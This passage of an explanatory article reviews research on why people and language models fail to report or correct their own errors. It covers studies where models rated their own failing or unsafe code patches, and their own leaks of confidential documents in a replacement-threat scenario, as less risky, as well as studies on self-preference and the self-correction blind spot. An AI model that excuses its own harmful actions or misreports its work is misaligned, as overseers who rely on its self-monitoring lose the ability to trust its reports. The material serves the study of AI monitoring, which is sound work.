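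The pattern of reports is better evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's explanation. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. They reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. If staff reported whatever had serious consequences, they should have reported far more of the deaths and disabilities. Nurses can be blamed for infections as well as falls, so fear alone does not readily explain why staff reported the falls but almost none of the catheter-related events.

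Training and visibility explain the contrast better. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals often teach staff to report it. An infection develops over days, may have several causes, and is common enough to seem a normal part of hospital care. Administrators at 34 of the hospitals told the investigators they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. Fear may still have contributed to the failure to report deaths, which carry the greatest risk of blame or a lawsuit.

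Hospitals may have begun to miss fewer harm events without staff becoming any more willing or able to report them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* compares the 86% of events that hospitals missed in the 2012 study with the 49% they missed in the inspector general's later study, of patients discharged in October 2018. The later study counted events that hospitals had found by any method. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often learned of the 94 events they had captured through medical record reviews (54%), followed by real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

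The later study also suggests that managers can share the plant operators' outlook. Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information. Their reasons for not investigating included that the harm was not preventable, or that they had known the cause immediately and dealt with it. If managers treat a corrected problem as finished, their staff have little reason to report one.

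### Errors that nobody points out

People can correct an error only if they notice it or hear about it from someone else. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* that physicians are not always aware of their errors, and that diagnostic errors are difficult to observe as they happen.

In a widely used definition, Graber and colleagues count a diagnosis as an error if more definitive information later shows that it was wrong, missed or delayed. Suppose a doctor treats a patient for pneumonia, and a week later a scan at another hospital shows that the patient actually had a blood clot in the lung. The first doctor made an error but will learn of it only if somebody passes on the result.

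In a hypothetical group of ten doctors, each sends home ten patients a year with a wrong diagnosis. Every patient returns, is equally likely to see any of the ten doctors, and gets the right diagnosis on the second visit, but nobody tells the first doctor. Each doctor then discovers an average of ten errors a year, one of her own and nine by colleagues. If her hospital asks her to list her own errors, she can answer honestly and still list, on average, only one of the ten she made.

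Immunity would not lengthen that list. If the doctors told one another what they found, each could list all ten of her errors, and her sense of how often she is wrong would change. Computer programs can also help doctors find their errors. Khan and colleagues describe programs that search patients' records for warning signs, such as an unexpected return to the emergency department, so that somebody can check whether the first diagnosis was right.

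Even a doctor who learns the outcome may not consider the diagnosis an error. Singh and colleagues define a diagnostic error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. The doctor who mistook a clot for pneumonia made an error by the first definition, but not by this one if nothing at the time pointed to a clot. A third definition, from the US National Academies, also covers failure to explain the diagnosis to the patient, so a doctor could have an error to report even if the diagnosis was right. Doctors working from different definitions will report different numbers of errors even if they notice the same events and are equally candid.

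Khan and colleagues mention a hospital medicine service that received more reports of suspected diagnostic errors after giving its physicians reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports. If physicians had been deliberately hiding every error they did not report, time to reflect should have made little difference. Because the service used all three measures together, it is unclear whether physicians noticed more errors, became more willing to count them as errors, or found the time to report them. Fear may also matter. Khan and colleagues add that people still often blame diagnostic errors on a doctor's skill or intellect, which makes these errors especially hard to collect through voluntary reports.

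A German survey shows how hard it is to tell, by asking people about themselves, whether they miss their errors or keep quiet about them. In *The relationship between health IT characteristics and organizational variables*, Gaube, Cecil and colleagues (2021) asked 445 hospital workers how often they had made a medical error in the previous three months, and how often their colleagues had, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (daily). The average answer was 2.19 for their own errors and 3.48 for their colleagues'. Most workers (308, or 69%) rated their colleagues' errors as more frequent than their own, 115 rated the two as equally frequent, and 22 rated their own as more frequent.

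The workers saw a list of 11 types of medical error before answering, so they had a more specific idea of what to count than the New York paediatricians did. Most still said they made fewer errors than their colleagues. Gaube and colleagues conclude that workers may be biased in how they perceive or report errors. There may also be no bias, since the question was about "colleagues" in the plural and some workers may have been comparing themselves with all their colleagues combined.

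The survey provides weak evidence that fear did not keep workers from admitting errors. If it had, workers in hospitals that handled errors openly and constructively should have admitted more of them, but they reported slightly fewer. However, such hospitals may also prevent more errors, which could hide any increase in candour. And only 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so those who cared most about errors, or felt safest discussing them, may have been more likely to reply.

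## The case that language models are lenient towards their own work

Researchers can test whether a language model is lenient towards its own work by opening a new conversation, which is almost the same as erasing its memory, and asking it to check the work as if someone else had done it. They can't do this with a nurse who gave a wrong dose and missed the error. If the model now finds a fault that it passed a moment ago, it was able to find the fault all along, and something about judging its own work prevented it from doing so.

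### The same work in three settings

Khullar and colleagues made this comparison with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of them from August 2025. They kept the work the same and changed where it stood in the conversation. For computer code, the prompts ran roughly as follows:

| Setting | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | A new conversation in which the user presents a proposed patch and asks how correct it is |
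| Same turn | A request to write a patch and then rate "your patch", both in one reply |
| Later turn | The patch as the model's own previous reply, followed by a request to rate "the above patch" |

The rating scale was the same throughout. For the later turn, the researchers inserted a saved patch as the model's previous reply.

The coding problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a patch works. To get plenty of failures, the researchers picked problems that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. In one task, the models wrote patches and rated their correctness. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe practices, such as writing code that lets an attacker insert database commands. They kept only the patches that followed this advice, then asked the models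 to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. Since all of these patches were unsafe, any drop in the risk rating was a mistake.

The other main tasks involved actions instead of code. In a simulated company, a model threatened with replacement handled emails and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also wrote 200 computer-use scenarios. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notices. This task was off-policy, meaning the models had not chosen the actions in the scenarios.

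### How the ratings changed

In a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the models rated their own patches in a later turn, and to 0.89 when they did so in the same turn. Given one failing and one working patch, the ratings put them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and about 11 times in 100 in the same turn, counting a tie as half a mistake.

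The models therefore had the skill to find most of these faults, but they were less able to use it on work they had just produced.

GPT-5 rated its own working patches slightly higher than an outside rater did, and its failing patches much higher. Because the increase was uneven, moving the threshold cannot correct for it.

Safety ratings changed in the same direction. In one setting, a model became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice. A fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so a developer can't tell from the ratio alone how many unsafe patches would be approved.

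Some ratings moved from one end of the scale to the other. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals towards leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals towards severity. Random noise alone should have produced about equal numbers of each.

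An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found a similar effect even when the model had no choice about the action. Models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases it did, and they suggest this may be because a long stretch of reasoning makes the conversation as a whole look less like the one in which the model did the work.

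### Being told and being shown

Two of the results show that a model's recognition of its own work does not fully explain its leniency towards that work.

In a fresh context, the researchers told each model that it had written an unsafe patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about where it came from. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within about half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings shifted substantially when authorship was implied by leaving the patch in the context where the model had written it.

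Placement was not enough either. When the researchers put another model's patch in the rater's earlier turn, the leniency usually shrank or disappeared. This also rules out the possibility that the fresh-context prompt simply sounded stricter, because a stricter prompt should have lowered the ratings of everybody's patches. For the coding tasks, the results come down to this:

| | Shown in a fresh context | Shown as the model's earlier reply |
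|---|---|---|
| The model's own patch | Little change, even if the prompt says "you wrote this" | Much more lenient |
| Another model's patch | Little change | Usually little or no change |

An explanation therefore has to account for why models are lenient only when the work is their own and the conversation presents it as theirs. Khullar and colleagues think the models somehow recognise their own answers. Their experiments do not show how, and such recognition need not involve anything like pride. They compare the result to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to look back on their own choices too favourably, but the models' ratings could follow a similar pattern for a different reason.

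The rule has exceptions. In the computer-use scenarios, ratings became noticeably more lenient even though the rating model had not produced the actions. With essays from other sources, seven of the ten models gave higher average harm ratings when the essay was presented as their own, and three gave lower ones. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points towards leniency for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points towards severity for Gemma 3 27B. These averages fit poorly with the paper's statement that shifts in the model's favour were more common on this task, although a few large shifts can pull an average away from the typical case.

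### How far to trust the result

The strongest comparison is between a fresh context and the original conversation, because the models rated their own patches in both. The comparison between a model's own patches and patches from other sources is weaker. In one of the paper's plots, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's, so some of the difference may come from the raters.

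Only the code-correctness task had an independent test of the ratings' accuracy. In the computer-use scenarios, the researchers estimated the true risk themselves. They also excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. Such responses show little leniency, so excluding them may make the models look more lenient than they were.

The researchers also describe their prompts and datasets as simple. Most of the models produced one piece of work and then rated it, whereas a coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone asks it to check the result. By then the program running the agent may have condensed the early steps into a summary, and nobody has tested whether the bias persists when that happens. The study also had few examples of models doing something seriously harmful of their own accord. However, the same-turn test used work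 from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating, which may have made the bias look smaller than it is in practice.

After the paper came out, a reader asked online whether models rate their own work more leniently than other models' work, which is a different question from whether they rate the same work more leniently in a different setting. The researchers replied with a grid in which each model rated every model's code. Models showed hardly any favouritism towards their own code in a fresh context, but they did favour it when the code appeared in an earlier turn. The reader took this as a clear yes for that format.

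The reader also noticed that almost all the models rated GPT-5's code lower than that of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. Ratings that separate working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 should normally put the stronger model ahead, so either the sample was unusual or the ratings are less reliable than that figure implies. It is unclear from the exchange which explanation is right.

### Self-preference is a separate question

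The near absence of favouritism in a fresh context is surprising, because earlier research had found that models prefer their own writing even when nobody tells them who wrote it. This is self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. It differs from self-attribution bias, which concerns one piece of work in two settings. A model could choose fairly between its own patch and a rival's in a fresh context, and still pass its own faulty patch straight after writing it. (It also differs from the self-correction blind spot, which concerns whether a model corrects an error, not how it rates one.)

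The best-known early evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose the better of its own summary and one by a person or another model. The models favoured their own, GPT-4 most clearly. GPT-4's summaries tended to be better, but not by enough to justify its preference. Human judges chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%.

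Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models also preferred them more strongly. The relationship also held when the models were trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. Those that recognised their own summaries less well also preferred them less. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference.

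Those models are several generations old, and later research has weakened both parts of the argument. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that only four ever identified themselves as the author of a text, and that accuracy was rarely better than chance. A model that cannot recognise its own text cannot favour it for being its own, which may be why the code ratings were so even-handed in a fresh context.

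The other problem is how to measure favouritism. A model that gets a maths question wrong may well choose its own answer over a correct one. But a model that could not solve the problem may also be bad at telling a right solution from a wrong one, and might have chosen anybody's wrong answer. Earlier studies that checked whether the chosen answer was correct still counted such choices as self-preference.

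Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate favouritism from poor judgement with an extra comparison. They start with a question that the judge (the model doing the choosing) answered worse than a second model. They show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with a bad answer to the same question from a third model, keep the better answer as it was, and ask again. Nothing in the new pair is the judge's own work, so a vote for the bad answer can only be a mistake. Subtracting one probability from the other leaves the part that depends on authorship:

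self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

They repeat this for every question the judge got wrong, averaging over the substitutes when there are several. They then use a statistical test to check whether the average difference is reliably above zero.

The correction can change the picture completely, as these four cases show. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

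| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers just as often. GPT-4 judged its own weak summaries more harshly than other models' weak summaries, on one of the sets of articles on which it had appeared biased in 2024. The two larger models, one Qwen and one Llama, did favour themselves, but those figures rest on only 50 questions for Qwen and 58 for Llama.

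Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 pairs of answers. After the correction, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and on average 10.4% of the measured self-preference was left. The remaining bias was more common in larger models, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

The method depends on the substitute answer being about as bad as the judge's own. If the substitutes were more convincing, the correction would remove too much. As a check, the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar though less precise. This check works best for questions with a definite answer. For the news summaries, GPT-5 decided which summary was worse, and people might have disagreed with it.

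Models can also favour their own name, though this is weak evidence of how they judge their own work. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own name or a competitor's to pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of answers. Through the API, which did not tell the model what it was, this fell to 53%, about chance. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. Telling a model what it is can therefore greatly change its answers to questions about that identity, even though telling models "you wrote this" barely changed how they rated a patch.

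### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the three-setting comparison on models released since March 2026. The closest is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To remove any clues from writing style, the researchers had the models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model repeatedly picked 20 from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made them about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

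Without labels, average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues allowed for some raters being stricter than others and for most raters liking some models' selections better than others'. This average excludes two models that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every quality. Before these adjustments, some models seemed to favour themselves. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models', while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The adjusted average agrees with the even-handed code ratings in a fresh context.

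The researchers then labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as either the rater's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label alone changed ratings by 0.43 points, and who had really made the selection did not matter. All ten models gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. Compared with its ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

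This effect is similar in size to the one in the earlier finding that stating authorship barely matters. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues described as small is 5% of a ten-point scale. A label probably has a modest effect, which is easier to see in a matter of taste than in a security check. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by only about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered feasibility ratings. They did not test work with right and wrong answers, so it is unknown whether a label makes current models overlook errors.

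Stated authorship had a clearer effect in *Who Flips?* (2026), which measured how often models changed their answer after reading a counterargument. They did so 7.1 percentage points more often on average when told they had written the counterargument themselves in an earlier session, and the rate rose in all seven models. But trusting their supposed earlier work made the models more likely to abandon the answer they had just given, which should not happen if leniency is a matter of defending one's latest work.

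A test of whether models resist correction also found no sign of defensiveness. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had models write short texts under rules that a program could check, such as using no commas. When a text broke a rule, the researchers offered an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it, both to the model that had written the text, in the original conversation, and to a different model in a new conversation.

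Over 85 texts, the authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always claimed to have found a fault in it, and the model said it preferred its original in only one of 39 rejections.

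The comparison between authors and outsiders is rough because the outsiders were different models with very different standards, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose texts they judged. Guey and Bougault also used older, mid-range models, because stronger ones made too few mistakes. And accepting a correction is easier than finding the mistake. A model that accepts a good edit to its own text might still have rated that text as faultless if nobody had pointed out the problem. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that readily fixes its errors is a good choice to look for them in the conversation where it made them.

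## The case that chat format and training data cause the failure

A language model can fail to correct its own mistakes even if it has no bias toward its own work. It predicts what text comes next, and that depends partly on whose turn it is in the conversation. When a user's message contains a wrong statement, a correction is likely to follow. But the assistant replies in the model's training data are mostly polished, so it sees few examples of an assistant stopping to retract something. On this view, the model can recognise the error but seldom checks text under its own chat role.

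If chat format and training data cause the failure, it should not matter who made the mistake. An error that an experimenter inserts into the assistant's turn should tend to go uncorrected, even if the model would correct the same error in a user's message.

### The same error in two chat roles

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues from a wrong answer placed at the start of its own reply. Nobody asks it to check anything. When its reply to a question about 1 + 1 began "The answer is 3", one model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the same sentence came from the user, the model said the answer was wrong and gave 2.

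Tsui gave three sets of questions to 14 open models, none of which reasoned at length before answering. A separate model judged whether each reply ended on the right answer.

| Questions | Source of the errors | Right answer, error in user's turn | Right answer, error in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A | A simple rule, such as being off by one | 91.0% | 49.9% |
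| 1,313 school maths problems | GPT-4.1, on Tsui's instructions | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| 448 harder maths problems | Real mistakes by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The self-correction blind spot is the share of its success at correcting the user's errors that a model loses when the identical errors stand in its own text:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

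A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 36.3% of the school maths problems when the error was in its own turn and 55.6% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, which means its success rate was about a third lower when the error was in its own turn. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 0.645.

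The blind spot is a ratio, so it does not measure how good a model is at correcting errors. A model that fixes 10% of the errors in the user's turn and 5% of those in its own has the same blind spot as one that fixes 90% and 45%.

The effect also appears in closed models and outside maths. Tsui found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and an average of 62.8% for four open models on logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects. The test requires the experimenter to write the start of the model's reply, which most closed models do not allow. Tsui tested no models newer than 2025, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

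The two versions also differ in the error's position, not only its role label. The model must begin a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together in this design, and so makes no claim about authorship itself.

### Training data and the word "Wait"

Models often begin a correction with a word such as "wait", "but" or "however". On the school maths problems, Tsui found 179.5% more of these words when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in the model's. On the harder problems, there were 73.6% more.

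Tsui then counted correction words in the example conversations that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In five such collections, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two collections of examples written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their examples are longer, which must account for some of the difference.

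To test whether the training data causes the blind spot, Tsui gave Llama 3.1 8B further training on 5,306 short examples from one of the two reasoning collections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The improvement extended to maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples were not about maths, which suggests that the model picked up a habit of correcting itself and not extra mathematical knowledge. On the school maths problems, the change looked like this:

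| Llama 3.1 8B | Right answer, error in user's turn | Right answer, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 65.2% | 1.9% | 0.971 |
| After it | 55.6% | 36.3% | 0.347 |

The extra training also made the model worse at correcting the user's errors, so part of this fall in the blind spot doesn't reflect better self-correction. If the correction rate for the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 1 − 0.363/0.652 = 0.443. Most of the fall comes from the higher correction rate for errors in the model's own turn, which rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to the corrections in the examples, though the examples may also have taught the model to work through problems at greater length.

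Tsui got an even larger effect from a much simpler change, which was to add the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% and raised their average accuracy after errors in their own turn from 29% to 75%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Adding one word cannot teach a model maths, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors.

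However, "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Tsui added it only after errors, so the experiment does not show how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they recovered more often from errors in their own turn than from errors in the user's. Developers train many of them by rewarding correct final answers, which allows false starts and corrections along the way. Two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 reasoning examples had an average blind spot 84.1% smaller than that of the models they started from. But the smaller of the two still lost about half its success on the trivial questions.

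Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 79.3%. The model had the same knowledge each time, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the 4.5%.

These results fit earlier and later research on self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues), a survey of research up to 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to correct their own answers in general tasks, but found that large-scale further training does. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy but bring limited gains for reasoning models, as we would expect if those models already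 correct themselves as they go. They may still rate their own work unfairly, since extra reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias.

### Steering a model towards a correction

Tsui also tried to change the apparent role of the text inside the model, without changing a word of the conversation. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of each error in both versions of the test, and averaged the differences:

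conversational-role direction = average of (activations with the error in the model's turn − activations with the error in the user's turn)

Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes an error in its own turn should make its activations more like those for an error in the user's turn. This technique is called steering. If the role causes the blind spot, steering should lead to more corrections, and an equally large push in a random direction should not. Tsui tried it on two small models. These are the results on the school maths problems, where the strength is the multiple subtracted:

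| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in model's turn, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Random direction, strength 3 | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| Role direction, strength 3 | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Role direction, strength 5 | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Error in user's turn | 65.2% | 89.5% |

This is good evidence that the role, or something that changes with it, affects whether these models correct an error. At the higher strength, steering closed nearly half the gap for Llama and about three fifths of it for Qwen. The steering direction came from the school maths problems but also worked on the other two sets, with one exception. It made no clear difference to Qwen on the trivial questions, where Qwen's blind spot was already small.

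Strong steering had side effects. Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% at strength 3 to 27.3% at strength 5. The model also sometimes wrote the label for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as though its earlier text had come from a user.

"Wait" barely moved either model's activations along the conversational-role direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that a second look tends to follow words like "wait". Chat format therefore explains only part of the failure, even for planted errors.

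### Planted errors and natural ones

The main limit of these experiments is that the models had not made the errors themselves, and nobody had asked them to look for any. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of their own mistakes models leave uncorrected in everyday use, or what share they would fail to flag if asked. Tsui stresses that the size of the figure reflects the controlled design.

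Tsui also took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set. So they had been able to catch at least that share of these errors. For the rest, they may have lacked the ability, or had it and again failed to use it.

Even these low figures may overstate the effect of the role. Tsui selected only mistakes that the models had failed to correct, so the models' success rate in their own turn was zero by definition. They might have corrected a few if given a second attempt in their own turn.

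Planted errors probably make the chat role look more important than it is. An experimenter can plant an error in a problem that is easy for the model, and the model will usually fix it once it checks. A model's own errors mostly come from problems that are hard for it, and moving a wrong solution into a user's message does not make the problem easier.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three very small models on four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. One in five training examples contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended in either a planted error or a natural one, which was an error made by a version of the same model trained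 only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often did not lead to a correction. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

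The planted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them at each point where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, and these reproduced more than 95% of the natural errors exactly. The researchers conclude that the models learned to correct planted errors but not the errors they were prone to make themselves in a particular context.

Tsui tested the retrained model on errors from other sources, so the 76.0% reduction from training may not carry over to the model's own mistakes. But Tsui's training examples contained corrections by reasoning models, which may transfer better than corrections of planted errors.

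### Asking a model to name the error

Flagging an error is different from correcting it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured flagging by asking models to audit their reasoning and checking whether they identified a planted error.

The researchers first let a model work on a problem, then inserted a false claim into its reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They let the model continue for two turns and kept only problems where it had not corrected the claim. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning and identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In the basic condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, they also repeated it word for word outside that reasoning, either in a user's message (with or without "Wait"), in the output of a calculator tool, or in a block labelled "memory" in a system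 message, which developers use to give a model background and instructions.

The study covered nine models and 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The table gives the results for arithmetic problems:

| Model | Named the error when it was only in the model's reasoning | Also in a user's message, without "Wait" | Also in a "memory" block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
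| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 53% | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 93% |

On logic puzzles that have no quick check, Llama rose from 0% to 93% and Qwen2.5 from 0% to 80% with a user's message. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one new position produced a statistically significant increase. Nine of those 10 remained significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

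The models often reached the right answer without flagging the false claim. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5 flagged it in 16.7% of the arithmetic problems but answered 76.7% correctly. Llama never flagged it but answered 70.0% correctly. The "memory" block raised Llama's flagging rate to 86.7%. Its accuracy fell to 56.7%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues say that these models recomputed the answer but rarely rejected the faulty step. Some may not have needed to recompute, because the false claim came after correct reasoning that may already have contained the right value. A developer who looked only at final answers would think that the models had dealt with the error, but someone who needed a record of errors would find almost nothing, as safety managers did at the Dutch chemical plant where operators quietly corrected their own mistakes.

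Chen and colleagues propose that models have learned to respond to statements from users and tools, but not to identify and reject a statement in their own reasoning. Warnings did not help Qwen2.5, which named the error in 3.3% of cases when told that its earlier thoughts might be wrong and in 0% when told that its arithmetic might be. But we would expect Qwen2.5 to name the error less often if those warnings left out the request to identify it.

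Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers tested whether repetition alone would explain the increase. They and their colleagues tried many ways of presenting the second copy to Qwen2.5:

| Where the copy of the false claim appeared | Error named |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In plain brackets, with no role label | 33.3% |
| In a meaningless tag, with no role label | 40.0% |
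| In a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a user's message | 43.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

Repetition within the model's own reasoning had little effect, so it cannot explain the large increases. The role label alone does not explain them either, since a system message with a nonsense tag worked no better than plain brackets, and a user's message worked only slightly better than a meaningless tag. For Qwen2.5, most of the additional effect came from words suggesting that the claim was stored information. The researchers ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5. Several of the other models responded strongly to an ordinary user's message, so the role may matter more for them.

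The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 to "Point out any wrong intermediate value by name", it did so in 33.3% of cases without a copy and 40.0% with the "memory" block. The gap was 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 53 points for the other four wordings. This may be partly luck, since each condition had only 30 problems. On the same problems, the basic condition gave 16.7% in one batch and 30.0% in another.

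The role also affected whether models accepted false claims. On problems that Qwen2.5 had solved correctly, it accepted a false claim in about 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. But adding one sentence that told the model to treat the "memory" block as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%, so an instruction can stop a model from checking outside text.

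The researchers kept only problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim, so their percentages do not show how often models miss errors in general. Because they planted only false claims, they could not measure how often models wrongly flag correct ones. The effect was smaller in models that already did well when asked to audit themselves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the planted error in all 57 trials, wherever the claim appeared, and GPT-4.1 did so in 82.4% of cases without any copy.

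*Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies the same idea to everyday work by moving the review of a model's output to a new session, where the output arrives as outside text. The paper proposes that this removes the cause of the blind spot, but it does not measure the blind spot directly.

### Do stronger models correct themselves less?

Changing the chat format can help only if the model can find the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step, and correcting it. Li had three older models each attempt 500 school maths problems, then tested them on the ones they got wrong.

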